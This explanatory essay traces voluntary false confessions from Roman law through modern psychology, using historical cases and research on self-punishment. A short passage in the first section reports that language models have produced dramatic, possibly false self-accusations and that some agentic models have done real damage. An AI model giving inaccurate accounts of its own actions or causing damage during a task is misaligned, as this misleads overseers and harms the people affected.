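# Voluntary false confessions to publicized crimes and their motives

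## What a voluntary false confession is

On September 10, 2025, a gunman shot the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. Moments later, 71-year-old George Zinn approached a police officer and yelled "I shot him, now shoot me," according to the Washington Examiner's *Man claimed to shoot Charlie Kirk to 'draw attention' from real gunman*. Zinn had not shot anyone, and in January 2026 he pleaded no contest to obstructing justice (Deseret News, 2026).

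His claim was a voluntary false confession, which is an admission of a crime the speaker did not commit, made without pressure or prompting from the police. Jurists and doctors puzzled over people who made such confessions long before psychology was a discipline, and psychologists have written about them since the early twentieth century. Most modern research on false confessions concerns the interrogation of innocent suspects, but it is also the source of the vocabulary, which needs to be defined first.

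In *The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World* (2004), a study of 125 confessions that American police had drawn from innocent people, Drizin and Leo start from the definition in Black's Law Dictionary. A confession acknowledges every fact necessary for a conviction, while an admission acknowledges only some fact that points towards guilt. Police and prosecutors often ignore this distinction and treat as a confession a statement that merely places the speaker at the scene, a hypothetical account of how someone might have committed the crime, or even a suspect's description of a dream. Drizin and Leo counted such statements too, because the consequences for the speaker were the same. The simplest definition of a false confession, which Farrugia (2025) takes from earlier work in *False Confessions*, is that a person confesses to a crime of which he or she is completely innocent.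 This definition excludes a minor accomplice who claims to have been the ringleader.

In 1985 the American psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman sorted false confessions into three types. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (2025), still use the scheme:

- In a voluntary false confession, an innocent person claims responsibility without prompting or pressure from police.
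- In a compliant false confession, a suspect who knows he is innocent gives in to questioning, usually to escape it or to gain some promised benefit.
- In an internalized false confession, questioning leads an innocent suspect to believe that he may have done it.

The last two types are both police-induced. Critics have proposed refinements, mostly to the internalized type, in which the suspect's belief in their own guilt often fades soon afterwards. Gudjonsson (2021) judges in *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* that the classification has survived these criticisms.

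### What "voluntary" leaves open

When psychologists call a false confession "voluntary", they rule out pressure from the police but very little else. Judges use the word differently. An American court deciding whether a confession was voluntary considers the interrogators' methods and the suspect's age, intelligence and emotional state. According to Kassin and colleagues, courts seldom find a confession involuntary when the police relied on psychological techniques, even deceptive ones. A judge may therefore call a confession voluntary when a psychologist would classify it as compliant.

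A confession can count as voluntary even if people other than the police pressured the person to make it. In *Self-Reported Voluntary Blame-Taking* (Schneider, Sauerland and colleagues, 2021), participants imagined that a relative, friend or acquaintance had driven far over the speed limit, stood to lose their licence, and desperately asked the participant to take the blame. Some of the drivers offered money. Taking the blame still counted as voluntary because no police officer had applied pressure, even though the reasons participants could tick for agreeing included "I felt pressured" and "I was scared".

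A confession can also count as voluntary if the person is mentally ill or destitute. Sture Bergwall, a Swedish psychiatric patient also known as Thomas Quick, confessed to more than 30 murders between 1993 and 2000. Kassin and colleagues list him among voluntary false confessors, though they also cite research on outside influences that contributed to his confessions. A destitute man who confesses to get a warm cell for the winter would also qualify, as long as no officer suggested it. "Unprompted by police" would be a more accurate label than "voluntary", but the older term is still in use.

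Some false confessions are partly voluntary and partly police-induced. Two men in Drizin and Leo's collection, Michael Scott Bottoms and John Jeffers, first drew suspicion by coming to the authorities with information that incriminated them. Police then interrogated both men and obtained detailed confessions containing facts that only the real offender should have known. Drizin and Leo counted both confessions as police-induced because the questioning had shaped them, even if it had not started the process. That seems fair, though another researcher could reasonably have classified them as voluntary. Police will almost always question a volunteer who walks into a station, and their questions may shape much of his second statement.

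### Proving a confession false

A false confession can be as detailed and fluent as a true one, so proof that it is false has to come from other evidence. Drizin and Leo hold that a confession can be proven false beyond doubt in only four situations.

A confession can be proven false by showing that no crime took place. Three people in Alabama confessed to killing a newborn baby and were imprisoned until tests showed that the supposed mother could not have given birth, because she had had a tubal ligation years earlier. Other confessions are proven false by showing that the confessor could not physically have committed the crime. In three Chicago cases, jail records showed that the man who confessed was in jail at the time. Sometimes the real offender is identified. Christopher Ochoa confessed to a rape and murder at a Pizza Hut in Austin, Texas, and years later a convict named Achim Marino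 came forward, led the authorities to the weapon, and proved to be the source of the semen at the scene.

The remaining proof is a forensic test that excludes the confessor, now usually a DNA test. Such a test does not always settle the case. The National Registry of Exonerations, an American database of overturned convictions, describes the case of Juan Rivera in its report on the years 1989 to 2012. Rivera confessed to a rape and murder in Illinois after four days of interrogation. DNA tests in 2005 showed that the semen was not his. The local prosecutor tried him again anyway, arguing that the semen came from someone other than the killer, and won a conviction that an appeals court did not overturn until 2011.

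Police induced the confessions in all these cases, but the same proofs work however a confession came about. Drizin and Leo mention in a footnote a New York man, Glenville Smith, who convinced police that he had abducted and murdered his girlfriend's thirteen-year-old daughter. She turned up alive, which disproved the murder. They still left Smith out of their 125 cases because he appeared to be mentally ill and to have confessed without any inducement.

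The standard is strict, and Drizin and Leo say that it biases their sample towards caution. In the typical disputed case, a crime did occur, the confessor could have been there, and there is no DNA to test. The confessor's retraction is weak evidence, since guilty people retract too. Police assessing a volunteer's confession have a much easier task, because they only need to stop believing it, not prove it false beyond doubt. As a result, many volunteered confessions are probably never proved false.

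### Why nobody knows how common they are

Kassin and colleagues say that no one can calculate a precise incidence rate for false confessions of any type. Voluntary ones are even harder to count because police can rule out the confessor within hours. The Utah Department of Public Safety's *Updates on Charlie Kirk Shooting at UVU* reports that police took Zinn in as a suspect and later released him. Officials took about an hour to say that he was not implicated in the shooting, according to WRTV's *Man claimed to have shot Charlie Kirk to allow gunman to escape*. That case had national attention, but a man who confesses to a less notorious killing and goes home the same afternoon leaves at most a note in a police file, and researchers have no way to collect such notes across thousands of police forces.

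According to The Jury Expert, Kassin thinks police are good at recognising volunteers, so volunteers' confessions seldom lead to wrongful convictions. This is an experienced researcher's judgement, not a measurement. Bergwall is a serious exception, because Swedish courts convicted him of eight murders before clearing him of all of them. But if Kassin is broadly right, the databases researchers rely on, which start from convictions, will miss most volunteers.

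The National Registry of Exonerations found that the defendant had falsely confessed in 135 of 873 American exonerations between 1989 and 2012.

| How the confession came about | Cases | Share of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly coerced | 82 | about 60% |
| Apparently voluntary | 15 | 11% |
| Defendant denied making it, or denied that it was an admission of guilt | 16 | 12% |
| Not classifiable | 22 | 16% |

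The second row covers only people whose confessions were accepted by the police, the prosecutor and the court, and who then found someone willing to reopen the case. An interrogated suspect's confession is much more likely to get that far than a voluntary one, because the officers who obtained it already believed he was guilty. The row's figure of one in nine is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all false confessions that are voluntary.

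Inclusion rules further limit which cases a registry records. *European exonerations* (Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers, 2026) describes the first 144 cases in a registry covering continental Europe. The registry admits only final convictions and excludes people whom a court found not criminally responsible because of mental illness. Both rules make sense for a registry of wrongful convictions, but the second must exclude some of the people who confess because they are ill.

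Few false confessions made to protect someone else appear in the records, and Schneider and colleagues give two explanations. Someone who takes the blame for a brother or a wife has a reason to keep quiet for as long as that relative needs protecting, and if the penalty was a fine or a short sentence, there is little to gain from reopening the matter. Schneider and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1,110 German retrials that found 66 false confessions, 22 of them volunteered to protect the real offender. That is a third, compared with 11 percent for volunteers of every kind in the American registry. The two collections come from different legal systems and cover different kinds of cases, and the gap between them suggests that the measured share depends heavily on which records are used.

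Surveys that ask people directly don't depend on court records, but nobody can verify the answers. *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent*, a study of German forensic patients, summarises earlier surveys of community samples in which 1.2 to 13.8 percent of respondents said they had confessed falsely at least once. These percentages depend on who is counted. Gudjonsson also reports a figure of 13.8 percent, from 2,726 school pupils in seven European countries, all of whom had been questioned by police. Unless a survey asks why people confessed, its total also mixes those who volunteered with those who gave in.

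Famous crimes still attract volunteers in large numbers. About 200 people confessed to the 1932 kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son, which is more false confessors than the National Registry found among all its exonerations over more than two decades. But that case doesn't show how many people confess to an ordinary burglary. Voluntary false confessions are well documented in famous cases, but they may or may not be common among false confessions overall. The answer depends partly on whether one counts confessors or confessions. Henry Lee Lucas, a Texas prisoner of the 1980s whom Kassin and colleagues also class as a volunteer, falsely confessed to hundreds of murders.

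### Four motives, and a new kind of confessor

Researchers mostly explain voluntary false confessions by four motives. Some people want attention, which confessing to a notorious crime brings immediately. Some feel guilty, perhaps about something else, and seek punishment. Some want to protect the person who did it; Kassin and colleagues think this motive, called blame-taking, is perhaps the most common. And some confuse fantasy with fact through a failure of reality monitoring, the mental process of distinguishing memories of events from memories of things imagined, dreamed or heard. Kassin and colleagues also mention a man who confessed to a murder to impress his girlfriend, which might count as a wish for attention, and another who wanted to mislead the police out of revenge, which fits none of the four.

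Since 2023 people have been asking the same question about language models, some of which have produced dramatic accusations against themselves. A language model is a computer program that developers train on a very large amount of text so that it can continue any text it receives. It computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, selects one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Developers usually train it further, on sample conversations and ratings of its answers, until its continuations read like replies from a helpful assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples.

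Language models are trained on text that includes crime reports, novels and many confessions, so they can generate a convincing admission whether or not anything happened. A model's statement that it did, or intends to do, something wrong is a self-accusation, and it can be true. Many models now run commands, send email and make purchases, and some have done real damage. If the developer has kept logs of those actions, the logs can be used to check the statement, as jail records were in Chicago.

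## Early explanations in law and medicine, from Rome to 1888

In the early third century, the Roman jurist Ulpian wrote a handbook advising provincial governors not always to believe people who confess of their own accord, because people sometimes do so out of fear or for some other reason. The passage survives in the part on torture (book 48, title 18) of the Digest, the anthology of legal writing that the emperor Justinian issued in 533.

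His example is a slave who confessed to a killing because he was afraid of going back to his master, and who also named accomplices. The governor, Voconius Saxa, suspected the confession was false but condemned the man anyway, so that he could torture the supposed accomplices and check the story against theirs. It turned out that neither they nor the slave had taken part in any killing. An acquitted slave would normally have returned to his owner, so the co-emperors Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus told Saxa to set aside the judgment and sell the slave, on condition that he never go back to that master, who would receive the price.

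The emperors took the slave's motive seriously and removed its cause. Saxa tested the confession by torture, which was brutal and, by Ulpian's own standards, a poor test. A few paragraphs earlier, Ulpian calls evidence from torture weak and dangerous, since some people can endure anything and others will say anything to stop the pain. He also reports a ruling by the emperor Severus that a confession does not prove a crime without supporting evidence.

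Classical Jewish law went further and excluded criminal confessions altogether. Flatto (2024), in *Evidently Not*, finds such a ban only in rabbinic law. Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher who codified that law, gave a psychological reason for the ban in his Laws of the Sanhedrin (18:6). A court may execute or flog a person only on the testimony of two witnesses, never on his own admission, because he may be one of those embittered people who long for death and stab themselves or jump from rooftops. Such a person might confess to something he had not done so that the court would kill him.

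It is less clear how much of the rule this reason explains. Maimonides begins and ends the passage by calling the ban a divine decree. In the sixteenth century, Rabbi David ibn Zimra pointed out that a wish to die cannot explain why the ban also covers flogging. He suggested that a person does not own his body and so cannot forfeit it by confessing. Flatto doubts that unreliability was the main concern, because in disputes over money the rabbis treated an admission as worth a hundred witnesses. So the ban is not good evidence that rabbinic courts often encountered suicidal confessors, though Maimonides found the motive plausible enough to include in a law code.

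### Two English cases

Robert Hubert, a watchmaker's son from Rouen in his twenties, said he had started the Great Fire of London. The fire began at Thomas Farriner's bakery in Pudding Lane in the early hours of 2 September 1666, burned for four days and destroyed about 13,200 houses.

A committee of the House of Commons collected the evidence, which appeared in 1667 as *A True and Faithfull Account of the Several Informations*. Hubert said that a man named Stephen Piedloe had brought him to London on a Swedish ship, led him to Pudding Lane on the Saturday night and handed him a fireball. Hubert said he fixed it to a long pole, lit it, pushed it through a window and waited until the house was in flames. He claimed that 23 people were in the plot.

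The surviving accounts suggest that Hubert volunteered his confession. The historian Ged Martin, in *Prof Ged Martin follows an unstable young Frenchman from Romford*, says that Hubert made himself a scapegoat by talking wildly in Romford, a town east of London. Lord Clarendon, then Lord Chancellor, wrote that no one had prosecuted or accused Hubert, in a passage quoted on the website Executed Today. A French merchant who had known Hubert since childhood visited him in prison and said he did not believe the story, but Hubert insisted that it was true and that Piedloe had promised him a reward. The committee's papers also contain a confession that was not volunteered. Watchmen had brought another Frenchman to a house in King Street, where his questioners said that if he was guilty, only the truth would save his life. He at first denied everything, then agreed that three hundred Frenchmen had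 conspired to burn the city.

The best evidence for Hubert's story was that he could find the bakery. His jailer, John Lowman, took him to the burnt district, where Hubert walked over the rubble and stopped at the right spot. Lowman pointed to other houses, then put Hubert, who was lame, on a horse and led him around the area, but Hubert kept returning to the same ruin. This impressed the committee, but it should not have counted for much, since by then it was common talk that the fire had begun at Farriner's, and a stranger could have learned where that was.

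Other details also contradicted Hubert's confession. Lowman searched for the Swedish ship and found no trace of it. Clamp (2022), in *Robert Hubert and the Great Fire of London*, reports that Farriner said his bakery had no window, and that the captain of Hubert's ship later testified that Hubert had landed two days after the fire began. The Chief Justice told the king that Hubert's talk was too disjointed to believe. The jury still convicted him on his confession, and he was hanged at Tyburn on 27 October.

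Several people had reasons to want the fire blamed on an arsonist. Farriner told the committee that he had checked every room after midnight, that no draught could have reached the embers in his one lit hearth, and that someone must have set the fire on purpose. Otherwise, he would have been responsible for accidentally burning down London. Martin adds that tenants had to keep paying rent on their burnt houses and repair the damage, unless an enemy had caused it. The committee insisted in its report that Hubert was secretly a Catholic, while Clamp says that he and his family were known Protestants.

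Hubert said he committed the crime for money, but that does not explain why he confessed to it. Clarendon thought him a "poor distracted wretch, weary of his life", who had chosen this way to end it. Maimonides had made the same guess about confessors in general. Several witnesses at the trial also remarked on Hubert's state of mind, and Clamp considers mental illness possible but the motive still a mystery.

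The other case began in August 1660 in the Gloucestershire town of Chipping Campden. William Harrison, the seventy-year-old steward of Lady Campden, walked out to collect her rents and did not come home. According to The Newgate Calendar's *John, Richard and Joan Perry*, his wife sent a servant, John Perry, to meet him, and Perry stayed out all night too. Searchers found a bloodstained hat. Perry eventually said that his mother Joan and his brother Richard had killed Harrison with his help.

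Perry confessed only after he had been questioned and held in custody, though people sometimes remember his confession as spontaneous. The main source is a letter by Sir Thomas Overbury, a local justice of the peace, printed in 1676 as *A True and Perfect Account of the Examination, Confession, etc.* In Overbury's account, another justice questioned Perry soon after the disappearance, kept him in custody for about a week and examined him again. Townspeople pressed him to say what he knew, and he told some that a tinker had killed Harrison and others that a gentleman's servant had. He then offered to tell the justice the truth, and under further questioning he accused his family. A modern researcher would probably call this a police-induced confession, or at best a mixed one, although the choice of culprits does seem to have been Perry's own.

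According to the Birmingham Post, a judge refused to convict the Perrys of murder in September 1660 because no one had found a body, but in March 1661 a second judge sentenced all three to death without one. John was the last to hang, and on the scaffold he said that he knew nothing of his master's death. About two years later Harrison returned to Campden and said that kidnappers had carried him off and sold him into slavery in Turkey. The reference entry *Campden Wonder* calls Harrison's story absurd and leaves John Perry's motive to "abnormal psychology", which does little to explain it.

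### What a corroboration rule can and cannot catch

The first of Perry's judges was applying a version of what lawyers now call a corroboration rule, under which no one can be convicted on a confession alone. In its narrow form, the rule requires independent proof of the *corpus delicti* (Latin for "the body of the crime"), which means the fact that someone committed a crime, though in a murder case the proof is usually a corpse. Nineteenth-century English lawyers generally held that a confession could be enough for a conviction, but many made an exception where nothing else showed that a crime had taken place.

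This protects people who confess to crimes that never happened. The Perrys would have been alive when Harrison came home if the second judge had followed the first.

The narrow rule gives much less protection to someone who confesses to a real crime that another person committed. *Arson*, a report of a French trial, includes such a case, which a medical expert, M. Perey, described to the court. A murdered child had been found in Switzerland, and a girl said that she was its mother and had killed it, describing the crime in detail. After a very long investigation, the authorities established that she had never been pregnant. Because the body was real, the narrow rule would have been satisfied from the first day. Nearly all notorious crimes are known to the public because they happened, so the rule stops almost none of the people who volunteer false confessions to them.

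Corroboration can also be mistaken. Weiss (2012), in *Classics in Psychiatry and the Law*, describes the case of the Boorn brothers of Vermont, who had fought with their brother-in-law, Colvin, around 1815. Colvin then disappeared. Years later their uncle dreamed that Colvin had been murdered and that his remains lay in a certain place. Searchers found clothing and bones, and one brother confessed under mounting pressure. Colvin turned up alive just in time to stop the execution. In Hubert's case, too, a court looking for independent proof of arson could have relied on Farriner, who swore he was certain that the fire was no accident.

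Francis Wharton, a Philadelphia lawyer and later an Episcopal priest, recommended a stricter test in his 1860 monograph *Involuntary Confessions*. Under this test, a court would first demand absolute proof that the crime occurred. It would then connect the crime to the person confessing and examine how far "insanity, or remorse, or bravado, or weariness of life, or delusion" might have influenced him. Hubert's confession would have had difficulty passing the second step, which also requires the court to have some idea of why innocent people confess.

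### Nineteenth-century lists of motives

Wharton took this advice from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, who had listed reasons why people say incriminating things about themselves outside court. Weiss reproduces the list:

- They discuss a crime with accomplices.
- They confide in someone they trust.
- They boast of a crime to a person they expect to admire it.
- They boast of something else that happens to prove it.
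- They talk carelessly.
- They try to deflect suspicion and do it badly.
- They break down from remorse or terror.
- They disclose the crime in pursuit of some larger advantage.

Bentham was mainly describing guilty people, and most of these items make sense only for them. But an innocent person can also confess to boast or to gain an advantage. Kassin and colleagues' review includes an innocent man who claimed a murder to impress his girlfriend, which fits Bentham's third item.

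Wharton was also more interested in the guilty. He believed that God gave people a conscience that forces crimes into the open, and he collected cases of murderers who confessed in their sleep or in delirium. False confessions were an awkward exception to this theory. He wrote that a conspicuous murder tends to produce "a series of pretenders to the honor" of having committed it. He placed these pretenders among the insane, but he also described a milder type. These people want attention for their sad experiences, begin to invent them, and finally add crimes to improve the story.

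Others confessed because they wanted to die. Wharton tells of a deserted woman who confessed to killing a baby she had never had, and who spoke of throwing herself on the scaffold instead of into the river. He thought people in this state soon begin to see their imagined guilt as real.

Wharton's oddest example came from a British naval official named Finlaison. Six sailors on a foreign station had confessed to a mutiny, though none of them had ever been on the ship or seen its captain. Finlaison thought they were homesick and had brooded on the crime until they believed they had committed it. They went home in irons with "a gloomy pleasure". If he was right, they wanted a passage to England first and came to believe in their guilt afterwards. But they may simply have lied to get home, and it is impossible to tell which from Wharton's account.

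Doctors tended to attribute all such confessions to insanity. Perey, the French expert, said that the insane quite often accuse themselves of crimes they did not commit or that never happened. He was giving evidence about a Madame R., who suffered from hallucinations and was on trial for setting fire to a house. Her counsel argued that the confession itself proved her madness. The prosecutor accepted that she was insane but still thought she had started the fire. The jury acquitted her. Whether or not she started the fire, the prosecutor's reasoning was sound, because an insane person's confession can still be true. Wharton had made the same point about people with mania.

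An unsigned article, *Vanity or Madness?*, made finer distinctions. It appeared on 22 September 1888, while London was following the Whitechapel murders, the killings of women in the East End now attributed to "Jack the Ripper", but it does not mention them. It begins with a man who had recently confessed to a murder committed seven years earlier. Police established that he had been at work when it happened, and the magistrate released him, complaining that he had wasted the court's time. A relative of the victim still believed the confession after the man had withdrawn it.

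According to the writer, some weak men suffer from a "morbid vanity" that is close to madness but distinct from it, though madness is the explanation that first comes to mind. The writer compares these men to burglars who exaggerate the number of their burglaries tenfold to a visiting journalist, and to men who propose marriage to women on trial for murder.

The article also describes a third group, the destitute, whose lives have been so hard that prison or death seems preferable. Some take to the road as tramps, because the parish will support their wives and children while they are away. Others steal in order to go to prison. The most desperate confess to murder. According to the article, they reason that courts seldom hang a person who voluntarily confesses an old crime, so they will probably get shelter for life. The article gives no figures and names no one who did this, so it shows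 what an observer in 1888 found believable but not how often people made such confessions. Still, it was reasonable to object that magistrates were sending all these people back to the street without supervision, on the ground that they had done nothing wrong.

Most of the modern list is already present in these writers:

| Motive | Who described it by 1888 | Among the modern four? |
|---|---|---|
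| Attention | Wharton; *Vanity or Madness?* | Yes |
| Guilt | Wharton | Yes |
| Confusing fantasy with fact | Wharton, Finlaison | Yes |
| Protecting someone else | None of these writers | Yes |
| Wish to die | Maimonides, Clarendon, Wharton | No |
| Shelter, or escape from a worse life | Ulpian; *Vanity or Madness?* | No |

Blame-taking is missing from these early explanations, perhaps because people who successfully took the blame kept quiet about it, as they still do. Ulpian's phrase "some other reason" could cover blame-taking, but he gives no example.

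The two motives that have dropped out, the wish to die and the need for shelter, are harder to fit into the modern four. The wish to die is not always a guilty person's search for punishment, because someone can be tired of life without feeling guilty and use execution as a means of suicide. Shelter fits even less well. Ulpian's slave did not want attention or punishment, was protecting nobody but himself, and knew that he had not killed anyone. Most of Europe has since abolished the death penalty, so a false confession there can no longer lead to execution, and public welfare has presumably made confessing for shelter less tempting. Neither change has reached everyone, so a police officer who wants to know why a homeless man has confessed to a murder should still find out whether he had anywhere to sleep.

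## Confession as relief from guilt: Münsterberg, Freud and Reik, 1908 to 1925

Wharton listed remorse among the causes of false confessions, but he did not explain why someone who felt guilty about one thing would confess to another. Psychologists took up false confessions early in the twentieth century. Hugo Münsterberg, a professor at Harvard, devoted a chapter to them in *On the Witness Stand* (1908) because he believed Chicago had just hanged an innocent man.

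### Münsterberg and the Chicago confession

In January 1906 someone raped and murdered a young married woman in Chicago. A young carpenter found her body in a barnyard near his home when he went to look after his father's horse, and his father called the police. The officers suspected the son because he looked as if he had not slept. At the station they told him he was guilty, and he denied it. They kept pressing until he suddenly confessed, and he added details each time he repeated his story. His friends gave him an alibi, but the jury convicted him. Newspapers argued that no innocent man would confess to such a crime.

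A Chicago nerve specialist asked Münsterberg for his opinion, and Münsterberg replied that the confessions must be untrue. He diagnosed dissociation, a splitting of the mind in which some memories and impulses separate from the rest, and thought the man had filled the gap with whatever the police suggested. Six days before the execution, the man said he remembered nothing of confessing, only a revolver pointed at him, a flash of steel and then a blur. Münsterberg thought the flash was the shock that had split the man's mind, as light reflected from a doctor's glasses had split the mind of a woman he had hypnotised.

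This part of the argument is weak. Münsterberg knew the case only from written and printed material, and the threat of a revolver pointed at a suspect could explain a confession without any trance. The alibi and the contradictions in the confession were better reasons for doubt, though neither proves it false by Drizin and Leo's standard. Even if the confession was false, the carpenter did not volunteer it. If Münsterberg was right about him, he made what psychologists now call an internalized false confession.

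Most of the other causes in the chapter also concern people whom someone had already accused:

| Cause | Münsterberg's example | Mainly applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Promises and threats | Minor offences | People under pressure |
| Hope of mercy when the evidence looks overwhelming | The Boorn brothers | Accused people |
| Exhaustion and suggestion | Salem prisoners, kept standing and awake | People under questioning |
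| Dissociation after a shock | Ann Foster of Salem; the Chicago carpenter | People under questioning |
| Wish to clear someone else | None | Volunteers |
| Delusional guilt | Hospital patients with melancholia | Volunteers |

Münsterberg gives one sentence to blame-taking, which the earlier writers had missed. He says much more about melancholia, the old name for severe depression, and describes patients who felt remorse for crimes they had never committed. One man became convinced that he had poisoned a friend who had died years before. Another patient might believe that he had started the last fire in town. Small faults from the past came to seem enormous to these patients, and they worked out their imaginary crimes in more and more detail.

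Psychiatrists still recognise delusions of guilt as a symptom of severe depression. Such delusions could lead a patient to confess falsely but sincerely, and the patient who claimed responsibility for the last fire in town had already attached his guilt to a real, well-known event. But Münsterberg's patients were in hospital, and he does not describe any who went to the police. He thought courts had little to fear from them because doctors could easily recognise the illness. He worried more about people on the border of illness, such as the pessimist who constantly reproaches himself and feels guilty without having done anything.

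### Guilt that comes before the deed

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, was interested in people who felt guilty without knowing why. In an essay in *Some Character-Types Met with in Psycho-Analytic Work* (1916), he says that respectable patients had often told him about thefts, frauds and even arson they had committed in their youth. He had attributed these to the weak inhibitions of the young, until some adult patients committed misdeeds during treatment. He concluded that they had committed the misdeeds mainly because doing so was forbidden, and that they felt better afterwards.

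In Freud's explanation, the guilt came before the crime. The patient already had an oppressive sense of guilt and did not know its source. Stealing something gave him a definite reason to feel guilty, which was easier to bear. Freud traced the original guilt to the Oedipus complex, his theory that children unconsciously want to kill their father and have sex with their mother, and held that a theft was a relief compared with those two crimes. He also pointed out that children are sometimes naughty on purpose to provoke punishment and are calm afterwards.

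Freud excluded from his theory offenders who feel no guilt and those who think their conflict with society justifies what they do. He left it to later researchers to find out how many of the rest it fitted. He said that other signs had shown that the guilt came before the misdeeds, but he did not describe those signs.

His follower Theodor Reik applied similar ideas to confession in lectures in 1925. Michael Niehaus reconstructs the argument in his critical study *„Geständniszwang“. Überlegungen zu einer Theorie des Geständnisses* ("'Compulsion to confess': reflections on a theory of confession"). Reik first explained his idea through the slips and absent-minded acts that Freud had analysed, and thought that even playing with a wedding ring could be an unconscious confession. He later turned to criminals who confess knowingly. The criminologist Hans Gross had found this hard to explain, because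 a confession regularly harms the person who makes it. Reik answered that offenders have an unconscious need for punishment.

According to Reik, between the crime and the confession an offender tries to hide the deed, even from himself, but also wants to admit it, and he gives himself away through slips and carelessness. Reik called this process *Geständnisarbeit*, or "confession-work". Its pain already satisfies part of the offender's need for punishment. When he has suffered enough, his superego, Freud's term for the part of the mind that judges and punishes, allows him the relief of confessing. The state then takes the place of his father, and he confesses partly to be loved again, like a child who admits to being naughty.

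### From guilt to a stranger's crime

Freud's patients had really committed their misdeeds, and Reik's theory concerned real offenders. Neither account was designed for innocent people, but together they suggest how a volunteer might come to confess:

1. A person feels very guilty, either without knowing why or about something for which no one will punish them.
2. No punishment comes, so the feeling continues.
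3. The person hears about a notorious crime that is serious enough to match the feeling and has no known culprit.
4. By claiming the crime, the person gives the guilt a definite object, as Freud's patients did by stealing.
5. The distress of confessing satisfies part of the need for punishment, and the person expects a court to supply the rest.

The fourth step is the most doubtful, because a false confessor who knows he is innocent, unlike a thief, has no remembered act to attach his guilt to. Kirkus Reviews' *The Compulsion To Confess*, a review of an English collection of Reik's work, quotes his view that confession in a sense repeats a forbidden deed that the person unconsciously desired. If so, someone who had only wished for a death might get some of the same relief from confessing to a killing. The step is easier to accept when the person is severely depressed and believes he committed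 the crime.

Niehaus argues that Reik's theory best fits an exceptional and fictional offender, Raskolnikov, the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. In the same novel, Nikolai, a house painter under arrest for Raskolnikov's murders, falsely confesses to them, and the investigator Porfiry concludes that Nikolai wants to take suffering upon himself. Dostoevsky imagined this motive some sixty years before Reik's lectures, but a novel isn't evidence that real people confess for this reason.

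### Do guilty people punish themselves?

For most of the twentieth century, little experimental evidence supported the idea that guilty people seek punishment, as a well-known review of research on guilt concluded in 1994. The evidence improved in 2009, when the Dutch psychologists Rob Nelissen and Marcel Zeelenberg published two experiments, described in Pacific Standard's *I Am Forever in Your Debt*.

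In the first study, participants imagined that they had failed a final exam. Some could retake the course in the spring, while others had to wait a year, at extra cost to their parents. Participants who had failed because they did not study and who had to wait were much less keen to join their friends on a ski trip. Nelissen and Zeelenberg interpreted this as self-punishment, although a student who has just cost his parents a year's tuition may also think he should not spend more money on a holiday.

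The second experiment tested real behaviour with a computer game in which participants' correct answers earned points for a partner, who was supposedly doing the same for them. The researchers rigged the game so that each participant earned only 20 points for the partner but received 80. In the next round, participants set the penalty for their own wrong answers. Those who could not make up for the poor result chose higher penalties, but those who could compensate the partner did not punish themselves.

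In 2011, Bastian, Jetten and Fasoli asked 39 students to write about a time they had behaved unethically and 23 to write about an everyday interaction, according to the blog Psychology of Pain (2011). Twenty of those who had written about unethical behaviour and all 23 in the everyday group then held a hand in ice water for as long as they could. The first group lasted 86.7 seconds on average and the everyday group 64.4, according to the University of Queensland's *Self-inflicted pain eases guilt* (2011). The first group also found the water more painful, so they did not last longer because they were numb to it.

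The remaining 19 students held a hand in warm water for 90 seconds instead. Guilt fell in both groups that had written about unethical behaviour, but more than twice as much after ice water, according to Pacific Standard's *Feel the Pain, Expel the Guilt*.

These results could have had other explanations. Perhaps any unpleasant emotion makes people seek a distraction, or perhaps students thought of the water as washing them clean. In *Moral Masochism* (2012), Inbar, Pizarro and colleagues tried to exclude both explanations by using electric shocks and adding a group who wrote about sadness. After a fixed first shock of 30 volts, participants received five more and could raise or lower each by 10 volts or leave it unchanged. The results covered 41 students, after the researchers removed five who had guessed the purpose:

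| Participants wrote about | Average shock chosen |
|---|---|
| The time they felt most guilty | 53.5 volts |
| The time they felt most sad | 43.7 volts |
| Their last grocery shopping trip | 43.1 volts |

Because of the 10-volt steps, nobody could average more than 60 volts, so the guilty students were fairly close to the limit. That limit was mild, since six colleagues of the lead researcher had found that shocks began to feel unpleasant at about 56 volts on average. The guilty group had only 13 people, but the difference remained when the researchers added more participants.

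Most participants did not say that their guilt was related to the shocks they chose. Inbar and colleagues think the participants were guided by an intuition they were unaware of, which is a modest version of what Freud and Reik proposed. The finding does not support the Oedipus complex, since the students felt guilty about things they remembered, such as lying or being unfaithful.

The evidence that pain relieves guilt is less secure. Among the guilty students, those who chose stronger shocks reported a larger drop in guilt, but this correlation again rests on 13 people. *Guilt is effectively induced by a written auto-biographical essay but not reduced by experimental pain* (2022) used a much larger sample than the 2011 experiment and casts serious doubt on the relief. The researchers made 102 people feel guilty and compared painful heat with warmth, or painfully cold water with lukewarm.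 They administered the pain themselves, however, so they did not test whether guilty people seek it out.

The emotion in these studies also may not have been specifically guilt. Shivaji and Fergus (2024) found that writing tasks did not separate guilt from shame in the way earlier work had led them to expect. The difference matters for confession because someone who is ashamed may prefer to hide.

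Even if guilty people punish themselves a little, confessing to a murder is a much more severe punishment. The students accepted brief discomfort in a laboratory, while a confessor risks years in prison. The students also felt guilty about their own acts, and none of the experiments gave them a chance to claim someone else's. A false confession can also do new harm by misleading the police and the victim's family, which ought to deter a person who already feels guilty.

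If people punish themselves only when they cannot make amends, as Nelissen and Zeelenberg's results suggest, this motive should be most common among those whose victim is dead or impossible to find.

### Can anyone check the motive?

Reik's explanations make it easy to attribute an unconscious need for punishment to any confessor after the event. He took defiance in an offender as a sign of an especially strong need for punishment. If an offender confessed without remorse, Reik said that the offender had suffered enough before confessing. He also thought that too strong a need could prevent a confession. Niehaus objects that the theory does not allow for an offender who never confesses, because under the theory his silence only means that the confession-work is unfinished.

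An interpreter could apply the same reasoning to Robert Hubert, and nothing in the records of the Great Fire could refute it. Freud thought humanity's sense of guilt in general came from the Oedipus complex, but something that nearly everyone has cannot explain why a few people confess to murders they did not commit.

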